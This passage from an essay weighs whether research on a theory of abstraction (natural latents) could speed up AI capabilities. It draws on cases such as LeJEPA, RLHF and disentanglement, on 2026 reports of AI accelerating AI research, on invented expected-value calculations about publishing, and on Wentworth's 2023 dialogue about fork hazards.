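The reason is easiest to see with a simple predictor that takes a weighted sum of two features. Such predictors usually include a penalty on large weights, which shrinks each weight by a fraction c/(v + c), where v is the variance (spread) of the feature and c is the strength of the penalty. When c is 0.1, each weight shrinks by about 9% if both features have a variance of 1. If the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, the first weight shrinks by 5% and the second by 50%. Uneven features are therefore much worse than even ones for a task that depends on the second feature, and slightly better for a task that depends on the first. An even spread gives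 the best protection against the worst possible task. Balestriero and LeCun also prove results for more flexible predictors, for which the Gaussian shape is best.

They then turned the theorem into a loss. Checking whether a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is Gaussian is hard, but it is Gaussian if its projection onto every direction is. Their loss, SIGReg, picks random directions, projects a batch of outputs onto each and penalises any departure from a bell curve. It picks new directions at every step to make up for using only a few at a time. The whole method takes about 50 lines of code and has one main setting to tune.

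It worked, though the first gains were more in simplicity and efficiency than in accuracy. Balestriero and LeCun trained more than 60 network designs without collapse and reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, using a simple predictor on top of a frozen encoder. On eight other data sets, a LeJEPA encoder with 304 million parameters averaged 79.5% with all the labels. I-JEPA, an older method, averaged 78.5% with twice the parameters and three times the epochs, and an improved I-JEPA was more accurate than both, at 80.7%. With only one labelled example per class, the original I-JEPA was also slightly ahead of the 304-million-parameter LeJEPA encoder, at 30.2% to 29.6%.

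The theorem and the method appeared in the same paper, and other uses followed within months. Four months later, *LeWorldModel* (2026) applied SIGReg to a world model. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) describes LeWorldModel as the first JEPA world model to train stably from raw pixels with SIGReg as its only protection against collapse. This work followed the "build a world model" route on a small scale, without any theory of natural latents.

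Two months later, *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proved that the method can recover the variables that generate its data. Suppose the true variables are independent and Gaussian, and each has a correlation of 0.9 between one view and the next. A feature that depends linearly on them can also reach 0.9, but a purely quadratic feature reaches only 0.9², or 0.81, and a cubic one 0.73. An encoder that makes its outputs for the two views agree as much as possible, while keeping those outputs Gaussian, therefore has to learn linear functions of the true variables. It recovers the variables up to a rotation. The paper also shows that, among the worlds it considers, this guarantee holds only if the variables are Gaussian.

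Later work found problems with LeJEPA's target, so the path from theory to capability may be less clean than it looks. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, point out that the original theorem is about the worst possible task, and that real tasks have structure which uneven features can exploit. They also show that SIGReg is a weak test. They built batches of 256 outputs that filled only 32 of 64 dimensions and tuned them to look as Gaussian as possible, and SIGReg's statistical test accepted 90% of them.

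Das and Chaudhari first tried a loss that enforces the theorem's Gaussian target more strictly than SIGReg does, which raised accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet from 78.9% to 80.0%. They then dropped one of the target's requirements, that the length of an output be independent of its direction, and accuracy rose to 81.0%. Ambiguous pictures tend to get shorter outputs, which seems to be useful. On the full ImageNet, their final version matched LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer epochs and ended 1.8 points higher.

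World models had a similar problem. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026) let the network learn an uneven target and reports more successful plans than LeWorldModel in four simulated control environments. Klindt and colleagues had proved that planning with LeJEPA's variables is as good as planning with the true ones, but only if the cost of a plan stays the same when you rotate the variables. A task in which a cup's position matters and the lighting doesn't would break that condition.

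So a theorem with the wrong target still led to a useful method. Engineers could then improve the method by discarding part of the theorem, because accuracy on ImageNet gave them a quick and reliable score. An alignment researcher who relied on a theorem to find the concept an AI is aiming at would have no such score to correct the theorem's mistakes. Imperfect theory may therefore be more useful to people building AI than to people trying to make it safe.

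### Results from safety research

The first two cases came from ordinary machine learning. In the next two, safety or interpretability researchers produced work that others used to build better models.

Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" appears again later, an induction head finds what followed the first "Harry" and raises the probability of "Potter". Interpretability researchers at Anthropic studied these heads to understand how models learn from their context. Designers of new sequence models, including H3 and Hyena, then tested for the same ability. They wanted an alternative to attention, the compute-intensive mechanism in standard language models, and used small pattern-copying tasks to find which abilities their alternatives lacked.

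*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (McKernon and Shovelain, 2023) relays a report that two capabilities papers cited the work on induction heads as a core motivation, and that their authors confirmed this. The capabilities papers came only about a year after that work. This is good evidence that interpretability can influence capabilities research, but the size of the effect is much harder to establish. A new architecture's speed or accuracy reflects dozens of design choices, and its designers might have found the same weakness with some other test.

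McKernon and Shovelain also mention Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. DeepMind studied how a model's size should grow with the available computing power, found that people had been dividing that power badly between model size and training data, and trained a model that beat its competitors. This is the nearest precedent for a law of how networks learn, although it isn't a spillover from safety, because DeepMind did the work for capabilities. The law predicted which training run would go best, and DeepMind used it immediately. By contrast, McKernon and Shovelain doubt that a detailed account of how one small network does modular arithmetic will have direct applications, because it describes a single network that has already been trained.

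Reinforcement learning from human feedback had a much more visible effect. Paul Christiano and others showed in 2017 that a system could learn a task from people's judgements about which of two attempts was better. Five years later, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model trained with such feedback to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The method had little to do with theory, but it shows that research done for alignment can substantially improve capabilities.

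In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano stands by his reasons for doing the work and is not persuaded by arguments that it did harm overall. He argues in part that companies could have made their models nearly as useful in other ways, such as training them to imitate good answers, so the method sped up progress by much less than its popularity suggests.

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner, who credits Christiano's post as a key influence, treats human feedback as a counterexample to a reassurance alignment researchers sometimes give themselves, that so many people work on capabilities that their own contribution can't matter. Christiano worked on human feedback for alignment before profit-seeking researchers did. Steiner accepts, in partial defence of the work, that companies mostly use the method for its intended purpose,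 but it can still bring dangerous models closer if it makes large models more profitable.

These positions are compatible, because human feedback may have changed who made the discovery and when, yet brought powerful AI forward only slightly. We can't tell from this case how much a theory of abstraction would matter, because that depends on how soon someone else would find it and what they would use in the meantime.

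### Theories that gave engineers little

Disentanglement research had a goal very close to that of a theory of abstraction. It aimed to take unlabelled data, such as pictures of objects, and learn a separate number for each underlying factor, such as size, colour and position. People hoped that systems with such representations would learn new tasks from fewer examples.

Unfortunately, unlabelled data alone can't tell you which factors are the real ones. Take two independent factors, size s and brightness b, each with a standard bell-curve distribution. Now define two blends:

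u = (s + b)/√2 and w = (s − b)/√2

The blends, u and w, are also independent and have standard bell-curve distributions. Anything that can draw a picture from s and b can draw the same picture from u and w by first converting them back. The two descriptions therefore produce the same collection of pictures, and you can't tell which is right from any number of them. The same is true of factors with other smooth distributions, because you can stretch each into a bell curve, blend them and then undo the stretching.

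Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2019 and backed it with a very large experiment. The results of methods designed for disentanglement depended heavily on settings and chance, and nobody could pick out the good runs without labels. They also found no clear sign that more disentangled representations let systems learn later tasks from fewer examples. This result matters most here because learning from fewer examples was the supposed gain in capability. Even a correct theory of how to separate factors might have done little for performance.

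The failure doesn't necessarily extend to natural latents, because their definition depends on dividing the world into parts, which is the kind of extra structure that disentanglement lacked. Researchers have since found many other kinds that help. Klindt and colleagues list changes over time, interventions and supervision, among others, and their own proof relies on pairs of related views. But even that proof recovers the true variables only up to a rotation, so an encoder could meet its conditions while storing u and w instead of size and brightness. Engineers may have managed well enough without a solution because a simple predictor can undo the blending, but a solution matters more to someone who wants to read an AI's concepts.

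The information bottleneck disappointed in a different way. It is usable as a training objective, but some researchers also offered it as an explanation of why deep learning works. In their account, a network first fits its training data and then goes through a compression phase, in which its layers discard irrelevant details of the input. This compression was supposed to explain why networks cope with new data.

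Andrew Saxe and colleagues tested this in 2018 and found that the compression depended mostly on which function each artificial neuron applies to its input. Some of these functions squash large values towards 1 or −1. As training makes the weights grow, many different inputs end up at nearly the same value, so the measured information falls. Networks with functions that don't squash large values mostly showed no compression phase but handled new data just as well, so an engineer who had added compression because of the theory would have been copying a side effect of the squashing functions.

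Researchers continued to use information theory afterwards, but often to explain things that engineers had already built. Balestriero and LeCun complain that theoretical studies of methods like theirs mostly justified existing solutions, usually in terms of mutual information, and gave too little guidance for new ones. The complaint is self-interested, since they were introducing their own method, but it also fits the history of REPA. REPA came before the theory that explained it, although the later explanations did lead to improvements.

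### Whether natural latents have improved a model

None of the methods above came from natural latents. REPA began with a measurement of existing networks, and LeJEPA with a question about prediction error. Klindt and colleagues prove a result that sounds much like a theorem about natural abstractions, but their review of earlier work on recovering hidden variables covers signal separation, temporal structure and contrastive learning, not Wentworth and Lorell's work.

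Someone elsewhere may still have used natural latents to train a better model, but there is no good public evidence either way. Wentworth and Lorell's claims for the mathematics are modest and do not include a method for training models. They describe their conditions as a first step towards understanding how minds come to share concepts, how people attach words to them and how a scientific theory can stay useful after a better one replaces it.

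If nobody has used the 2025 paper, that would be only weak reassurance, because a year is a short time to find a use for a theorem that comes without an algorithm. Human feedback took five years to go from a demonstration to a language model that people preferred to a model a hundred times larger. A fair comparison between a natural latent objective and LeJEPA or REPA would be more informative, whichever did better.

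### How far the cases carry over

Theories probably turn into capabilities much less often than these four or five successes and two failures suggest. People remember these cases because something happened. REPA is famous for its speed-up, and disentanglement is a well-known failure only because so many people had tried it. Most theoretical papers about representations presumably led to nothing, so nobody lists them.

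The cases are more useful as evidence about which results transfer. Most of the successes began with experiments. LeJEPA is the only one that began with a theorem, and the theorem concerned a loss that engineers could put directly into a training run. A loss isn't enough by itself, since disentanglement and the information bottleneck had losses too. The successes also improved a score that engineers already cared about. The translation guarantee for natural latents has neither advantage at present, but an efficient search algorithm could easily have both.

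None of the successes was a general theory of abstraction, so such a theory could affect capabilities more or less than they did. REPA and LeJEPA have shown most of their gains on images, and they could easily do less for text or computer code. A general theory might work in all of these domains, which would make it far more consequential than any single method here. It might also be so abstract that specialised methods outperform it in every domain.

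Steiner suggests worrying less about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better and more about research that helps make entirely new abilities possible. By that standard, REPA is a fairly mild case, because it reduced the compute needed to train an existing kind of image generator. LeWorldModel is closer to the research Steiner worries about, because its stable training from raw pixels removed an obstacle to building systems that plan. That stability came from a theorem about how an encoder's outputs should be distributed.

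The delays also vary greatly. A finding with no obvious use can go years before anyone builds on it, but SIGReg, a new loss, was used in a world model within four months, and critics had produced faster replacements within about a year. If someone turned natural latents into a loss that clearly beat these methods on a standard test, other people would probably start improving it before alignment researchers worked out how to use it.

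## Estimating the net effect of a result

The net effect of a result depends on its counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner a capability arrives because of the result than it would have otherwise. Even if engineers use a theory of abstraction to build something, the theory may not have sped them up much, because they might soon have built it another way.

Suppose an alignment researcher publishes an efficient search algorithm for natural latents in January 2028, and by December engineers have used it to build a planner that learns from a tenth of the usual data. If the same engineers would otherwise have reached the same performance by June 2029 with features copied from an existing network, the publication brought the planner forward by six months, even if nobody else would have found the algorithm for three years. If powerful AI is also held up by something unrelated, such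 as a shortage of chips, having the planner six months earlier may not bring powerful AI forward at all.

The date when others would have found the theory gives only an upper limit on how much it speeds up capabilities. The actual speedup is probably well below that limit, because engineers already have decent substitutes, such as REPA and LeJEPA.

### The technology tree and the two tanks

In *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, Steiner turns his technology tree into a toy game. Players unlock technologies from left to right, faster when they have stronger prerequisites. Superintelligent AI technologies are red if the AI goes badly and yellow if it goes well. As soon as anyone unlocks a red or yellow technology, the hastiest researchers start building it, so you win only if a yellow one comes first. Most other players have different aims. Some are curious and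 want to unlock as much as possible, some want a profitable technology along the way, and some head for the nearest superintelligence of either colour. Others share your aim, but you have trouble coordinating with them.

Steiner advises a strong player to take the shortest path to a yellow technology that doesn't pass too close to a red one. A weak player should instead guess where mainstream research will end up, and do work that would favour yellow technologies there. Researchers on abstraction are few and have little computing power, so they are weak players. If mainstream research keeps producing larger networks trained by gradient descent, it would be better for these researchers to work on ways to find human concepts inside such networks than to design an entirely new kind of learner, which might open another path to a red technology.

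In this picture, a theorem's value depends on what else people can do. Engineers don't need the theory to reach a red technology if they can already learn good representations by other means. The theory also won't get alignment researchers to a yellow one if they still can't aim an AI at a concept after finding it.

Nobody can see the whole tree, and people disagree about the colours. One reader of Steiner's post argued that if current hardware is too weak for any AI to take over, then every technology is arguably yellow for now. Another replied that the hardware of 2023 was already dangerous, and that we were safe only because nobody had found a good enough algorithm. Someone who believes that should worry a lot about a theory that might help people find one. Steiner had no neat solution when asked how to handle such disagreements. He thinks you should let other people's views sway you,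 partly for social reasons, but that sometimes you should go ahead anyway.

A simpler model has two fuel tanks, one for capabilities and one for alignment. Most research adds something to both, in different proportions, and we lose if the capabilities tank fills first. The commenter Raemon described this model under Steiner's post and credited it to a conversation with Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher. Another commenter traced the metaphor to an older post, so its origin is uncertain.

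Even within the model, it can be wrong to prefer research that adds more to the alignment tank than to the capabilities tank. Suppose the capabilities tank needs 40 more units and gains 10 a year, so it will be full in four years. The alignment tank needs 15 and gains 3 a year, so it will take five, and we lose by a year. Now add a project that puts 8 units into capabilities and 6 into alignment. The capabilities tank fills in 3.2 years and the alignment tank in 3, so we narrowly win. The project helped because the alignment tank had been filling so slowly that 6 units saved two years.

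Steiner drew his tree largely in reaction to ratio pictures like this. He found that they summarised the results of a decision about research but didn't help him summarise his reasoning.

### Whether one contribution gets lost in the crowd

Steiner's first reply to people who say that their own work can't matter when so many others work on capabilities was the example of human feedback. His second is that one person can do a noticeable share of the work in a sub-field. He puts the whole field at roughly 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment workers, which makes any one alignment researcher look negligible, but only about 50 papers at ICML 2022, a large machine-learning conference, were about robustness in deep learning. One more good paper would have been about a fiftieth of that sub-field's work.

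Steiner then lowers his estimate of the crowd further, because many of those papers offer simple tricks for current products. An alignment researcher thinking about superintelligent AI wants robustness that would still matter for such a system, and that kind is also more useful for building one. Steiner guesses that this leaves an effective crowd of about 10.

If 50 papers make up a year of progress, one more moves the sub-field forward by about a week. If only 10 of them count, it is about five weeks. Both time estimates are probably too high, because ICML is only one of several large conferences. They also describe progress in robustness, which may or may not be what is delaying powerful AI. Steiner calls the drop from 50 to 10 a "guesstimate".

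The reply only partly applies to abstraction, because the people who might find the theory are different from those who might make it unnecessary. Wentworth and Lorell have done most of the public work on natural latents. Even including Sam Eisenstat and a handful of others, probably fewer than 10 people could find the theory. Steiner's point about future-minded research also fits abstraction better than robustness, since the theory is about what any learner should learn. So a researcher who solved the problem couldn't assume that somebody else was about to.

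But many people could develop methods that make the theory unnecessary for engineers. Researchers quickly improved on both REPA and LeJEPA. If someone derived a training objective from natural latents that performed 10% better than either, other methods would soon match it, even if nobody else was close to proving the theorem behind the objective.

Dividing a year of progress by the number of papers is also a poor way to value a theory. It works tolerably when every paper offers a small trick, but most theorems have no practical effect and a few remove an obstacle for a whole field. An average saving of five weeks per theorem could come from 49 theorems that save nothing and one that saves five years. A researcher with an ordinary theorem therefore has less reason to worry than the average suggests, and one who has just found an efficient search algorithm has much more.

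### The baseline in 2026

Steiner was counting people, but by August 2026 AI agents were also doing research and engineering. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing this work at any one time on the most-used internal platform at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work that Anthropic measured.

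Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which is AI speeding up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that in August the company did not believe its models had reached that threshold.

Newer evidence points the other way. METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings in November. Its main estimate, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this, and thinks most of the acceleration by October 2026 was due to AI. A big research breakthrough may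 have helped start the acceleration, as 80,000 Hours explains, but can't account for how long it has lasted.

The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Lorica (*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how you analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if you include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

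The faster the field already moves, the less time any one idea saves. If the field now moves twice as fast as it did in early 2025, everyone else catches up in three months with a method that was worth six months of progress at the old pace. As far as the public record shows, Anthropic reached this pace without a theory of abstraction, although the material it redacted could conceivably include a theoretical idea.

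Some kinds of idea may have become more valuable, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on the compute they have for experiments:

rate of progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress with labour alone takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra estimates, very tentatively, that Anthropic's researchers now get as much done as if they were working ten times faster. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, so anything that lets them skip some becomes more attractive. If a theory let them skip half their experiments, it would have the same effect in this model as doubling their compute, and algorithmic progress would go about 41% faster. A good theory could therefore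 matter even when very many researchers are already working on AI, though nobody has shown that natural latents would let anyone skip an experiment.

Agents could also increase a publication's effect by making its ideas cheaper to test. To use invented figures, suppose a new training objective would save a company $1 million if it worked, and testing it takes $20,000 of a researcher's time. The company should test it only if the chance of success is above 2%. If agents can run the same test for $500, the chance only has to be above 0.05%. Obscure theorems have been less likely to speed up capabilities because nobody bothered to test them, and cheap agents would remove that protection.

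The easiest part of such tests, rerunning existing code, now takes almost no effort. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems successfully reran about 20% of the published papers in a benchmark in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later. But that benchmark supplies the code and data, and a theorem about natural latents comes with neither, so an agent would first have to turn the theorem into something it could run.

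For less tidy work, the results are improving but still modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Claude models to help them make a training script run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. That is a large gain between model generations, but it comes from a pilot with a single, clearly scored task.

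Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is less impressed. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers "No", based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval. People also remain a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic once Claude was writing so much code.

Anthropic evidently thinks that ideas still matter at the current pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly on the grounds that publishing what drives the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the information commercially sensitive, so the company had a second motive. And Anthropic was protecting things that already work in its own training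 runs, which are very different from an untested theorem.

For the published theorems on natural latents, the faster baseline and the many substitutes probably matter more than the ease of testing, because an agent would have little to test. But agents could try an efficient search algorithm on dozens of data sets within days of publication, so people would soon know whether it worked.

### A calculation with invented numbers

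Nobody has measured the chance that a theory of abstraction will succeed, or what it would be worth. Every number in this calculation is invented, so the calculation only shows how the quantities combine.

Suppose a research programme publishes everything. It has a 5% chance of fully succeeding and delivering the alignment methods, which would raise the probability of a good outcome from advanced AI by 4 percentage points but also bring powerful AI forward by six months. It has a 20% chance of producing a partial theory that improves learning but doesn't deliver the alignment methods. This would add only 0.2 points and bring powerful AI forward by two months. Otherwise the programme has no effect. Each month of acceleration lowers the probability of a good outcome by 0.3 points, because people have less time to prepare.

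| Result | Chance | Benefit (points) | Acceleration | Cost (points) | Net if it happens | Net × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 5% | +4 | 6 months | −1.8 | +2.2 | +0.11 |
| Partial theory | 20% | +0.2 | 2 months | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.08 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **+0.03** |

The programme is slightly better than doing nothing, by three chances in 10,000. On average it makes powerful AI arrive 0.7 months earlier, and partial theories account for more than half of that.

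Suppose the researchers withhold partial results, and that this halves the acceleration those results cause, from two months to one. (Some acceleration remains because ideas leak and other people rediscover them.) The acceleration from a partial theory then subtracts 0.3 points instead of 0.6, for a net effect of −0.1. Multiplying by the 20% chance of a partial theory gives −0.02, so the total rises to +0.09, three times the total if they publish.

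This holds only if withholding doesn't make success less likely. It might, because a small private group has fewer people to find its mistakes. If withholding lowers the chance of full success to p, the total becomes 2.2p − 0.02, which equals the 0.03 from publishing when p is about 2.3%. So withholding is better unless it cuts the chance of full success by more than half.

A withheld partial theory may also do less good, since fewer alignment researchers can use it. If withholding halves the 0.2 points of benefit as well as the acceleration, the total is +0.07, and withholding is better than publishing only if the chance of full success stays above about 3.2%. Someone who believes outside criticism doubles a theory's chances would have a reason to publish, even with these fairly unfavourable numbers.

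### Why "it probably won't work" settles little

When harm and benefit both require a theory to succeed, a low chance of success makes the expected harm and benefit smaller but doesn't change which is larger. People who work on ambitious theories often expect to fail, and they may wrongly take this as a reason not to worry about capabilities. If we ignore partial theories, the expected effect is the chance of success multiplied by 2.2 points, which is positive whether the chance is 50% or 0.1%. If each month subtracted 0.8 points instead of 0.3, the net effect of success would be 4 − 4.8 = −0.8 points, and the expected effect would be negative at any chance of success. A low chance of success is still a good reason to work on something more promising.

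Partial theories can change the sign of the net effect because they separate the harm from the benefit. In the table, full success gains 2.2 points and a partial theory loses 0.4, so the programme does good on balance as long as a partial theory is less than 5.5 times as likely as full success. With a 20% chance of a partial theory and a 5% chance of full success, it is four times as likely. If the chance of full success drops to 3% and nothing else changes, the total falls to −0.014.

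A pessimist therefore has to say where the project is likely to stall. If it will stall before producing anything usable, it is harmless. If it will probably produce a better way to train networks but stall before anyone can use it to find an AI's goals, pessimism is a reason to worry more. The second outcome could easily happen, as LeJEPA's flawed but useful theorem suggests.

But not every partial theory would be as bad as the one in the table. At 0.3 points per month of acceleration, a gain of 0.2 points offsets about 20 days. A sharper translation guarantee might well speed up capabilities by less than that, since it helps engineers only indirectly, but a fast search algorithm that couldn't identify an AI's goals would probably speed them up by more.

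The table also assumes that each lost month does the same harm in every row, which may overstate the programme's net benefit. Full success is most likely if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. In that case, AI systems would tend to have concepts like ours anyway, and building them quickly would be less dangerous. A theory is more likely to stall if different minds form different concepts, which is also when we would most need extra time. If full success stays at +0.11 but each lost month does 0.4 points of harm in the cases where the theory stalls, the partial theory contributes −0.12 and the total becomes −0.01. The benefit of full success might shrink too, since a theory that reveals an AI's concepts is less useful if those concepts wouldn't have been very strange anyway.

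### What a month is worth

The totals depend heavily on the harm per month, and people disagree even about whether the effect is harmful or beneficial. Here are the results for several values of the harm per month, with everything else unchanged.

| Cost of one month (points) | Publish everything | Withhold partial results |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (acceleration helps) | +0.31 | +0.29 |
| 0 | +0.24 | +0.24 |
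| 0.1 | +0.17 | +0.19 |
| 0.3 | +0.03 | +0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.26 |

Publishing stops being worthwhile at about 0.34 points a month, close to the 0.3 in the example. Nobody can estimate this quantity well enough to tell 0.3 from 0.4, so two people could agree on everything about abstraction and still disagree about whether to publish.

Speeding up AI by a month is usually considered harmful because people would have used that month to make AI safer. Anthropic has acted as though a month or two is useful. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. The article is scornful, and points out that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the original or the new start date. A delay at one company is also worth less than a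 delay everywhere, because competitors keep going. The average acceleration in the example is only three weeks, but it affects the whole field, so it is worth caring about if Anthropic is right about the value of its own delay.

The month we would lose is also likely to be an unusually good one for safety research. Acceleration removes the last month before powerful AI arrives, when there are more safety researchers and they have better tools. OpenAI reports that the time its staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. If that growth continues, a month in 2028 will contain far more safety work than a month in 2026.

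On the other hand, only a small share of each month's work goes to safety. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint. If everyone slows down equally, most of the extra time still goes into building more capable systems, and the value of the delay depends on how well people use the rest.

Some people think acceleration can help because an early, gradual arrival of powerful AI is safer. They argue that computing power keeps accumulating, so an AI invented later might suddenly have far more of it to exploit than one invented now. This argument supports a theory of abstraction less than it supports other kinds of acceleration. A theory that lets systems learn more from less would bring powerful AI forward to a time with fewer chips, but each chip would also do more. If training became much cheaper, more groups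 could afford to build dangerous systems, including careless ones.

Because the baseline is now faster, an idea of a given size may bring AI progress forward by only half as much time. The accelerations in the example would then be three months and one month, and publishing everything would net +0.135. But losing a month in which AI improves twice as fast may also be twice as harmful, particularly if AI tools speed up safety research too. With both changes, the total returns to +0.03.

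There may also be very little time left for a theory to have an effect. Cotra notes that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Plenty could interrupt that trend, but if the extrapolation is even roughly right, a theory that still lacks its main algorithm would probably arrive too late to do much good or harm. AI systems might also complete the theory themselves, in which case a human researcher's work would make little difference, good or bad.

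### Whether better understanding is worth some acceleration

Critch, to whom Raemon credited the two tanks, thinks no technical safety research is safe in itself, because the effect of a result depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An AI that reliably obeys its user will help that user build an unsafe AI if asked. Interpretability helps developers understand what they are building, so they build it faster. A truthful AI can give true answers to someone with a dangerous project. He thinks advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies can sell a system more easily when it does what people want.

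He doesn't conclude that people should stop doing this research, and he accepts that developing AI sooner could sometimes make us safer. He advises researchers to think concretely about how people will use their ideas. For abstraction, that would mean asking which companies have the data, the agents and the motive to try a new training objective, and whether any of them would also use the theory to check their systems' goals.

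Steiner is more willing to accept some acceleration in exchange for progress. He thinks that doing nothing makes sense only if every path to good superintelligent AI unlocks the bad kind much earlier, and even then it would gain only a few extra months. Otherwise, somebody has to do the research that leads to the good kind, and some of it will help other people too. But he also thinks you should sometimes give up a project that looks safe and profitable if you don't like what it would lead to a few steps later.

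Much of the disagreement is about which disaster to expect. If the main danger is that people can't get a powerful AI to pursue any goal they choose, then understanding its concepts is worth a fair amount of acceleration. In the invented example, 4 points of benefit would offset 13 months of acceleration. If the main danger is that the AI works as intended for people with bad intentions, or for companies racing each other, the same understanding might be worth much less than 4 points. It could even make things worse, because a theorem for determining when an AI shares your concept of a thing is just as useful to someone who wants the AI to destroy that thing.

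## What researchers on abstraction have said and done about publishing

Wentworth has publicly given the danger of sharing his work as a reason not to write it up. He did so in *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* (Wentworth, Habryka and Lorell, 2023), an October 2023 conversation with Lorell and Oliver Habryka on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their results. Habryka was assessing Wentworth's application for a grant to study natural abstractions and perhaps release products that would test his ideas. He wanted to understand the research first, but Wentworth hadn't written much about its current direction, so Habryka proposed a discussion that other people could read.

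### The 2023 dialogue

In the conversation where he worried about sharing his work, Wentworth started by stating his and Lorell's main result from the previous few months, an early version of the translation theorem.

Habryka spent most of the time checking whether he understood the result, and his best objection was about oak trees. Wentworth had used the typical genome of a species as an example. You can estimate it from a few oaks, and once you know it, one oak tells you little more about another. Habryka asked him to imagine that someone had carved Wentworth's social security number into two oaks. You could then ignore any one tree and still find the number on the other. The number therefore passed the redundancy test that Wentworth had just described, though nobody would call it part of what an oak is. (Lorell suggested that Wentworth make the example more concrete by telling them the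 number.)

Wentworth replied that a stricter test would exclude the number by requiring that you could still work it out while ignoring more than one tree. He said that he and Lorell typically want such a test. Two years later, they based their September 2025 paper on a stricter form of redundancy. Habryka had found a weakness in the looser test during a single conversation, though he may not have influenced the paper.

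Habryka asked Wentworth why he was thinking about products when he could be writing up his proofs. Wentworth answered that he had already written up a lot over the previous few years, and almost nobody had usefully built on the technical parts. He also had to worry about "fork hazards", because the work might be "dangerous to share in exactly the worlds where it's most useful". He hoped products would give him better feedback than other people's comments did. He thought they didn't need much polish, since even a crude product should be able to do something new if the theory was good.

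Habryka answered that publishing attracts other researchers to a field and also makes your own beliefs more reliable, because other people can find your mistakes. He admitted that you can sometimes reach well-founded beliefs without public argument, but thought this was fairly rare in alignment research.

Wentworth agreed in principle, but said that in practice fewer than half a dozen people had ever usefully identified technical problems in his work. He often found problems himself when writing, but he thought he could get that benefit in other ways. Habryka thought six was a decent number, and wasn't sure the founders of quantum mechanics or relativity had needed more.

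They then discussed what sort of product Wentworth had in mind. Habryka suggested two possibilities, an ordinary startup or something like the web tools that Chris Olah's interpretability team releases with its research, which let people look inside a neural network. Wentworth said it would be somewhere in between. He said making money would be a very useful sign that the theory worked, but he and Lorell didn't want to spend their lives running a company.

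The conversation ended there, without Habryka addressing the danger of sharing. Wentworth's two reasons are in some tension, because if almost nobody builds on his papers, almost nobody is using them to build dangerous AI. Wentworth could fairly reply that low interest in theorems without an algorithm is weak evidence of how people would treat a theory that worked. Engineers adopted LeJEPA's new loss within months, for example. In that case, his worry is mainly about future results, and he has much less reason to hold back the kind of theorem that readers had been ignoring.

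In the comments, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, was surprised that Habryka had argued for publishing while Wentworth wanted to hold back, and said that people need ways to do deep work in private. Wentworth clarified that they had been discussing how he and Lorell could avoid losing touch with reality, and that Habryka hadn't been setting conditions for a grant. Joseph Bloom asked how anyone could sell a product while keeping the ideas behind it secret. To win customers' trust, a seller has to explain the product, and each explanation gives them clues about those ideas.

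A reader called LawrenceC guessed that Wentworth's product would be an algorithm that identifies abstractions in some domain where good ones are valuable. That is very close to the efficient search algorithm that engineers could use most directly. Even if Wentworth kept the code secret, a working product would show that such an algorithm exists, and competitors who had dismissed the theory would then have a good reason to read his old posts. A product could therefore reveal more than an obscure proof would, although it would also be a much better test of the theory.

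### What makes something a fork hazard

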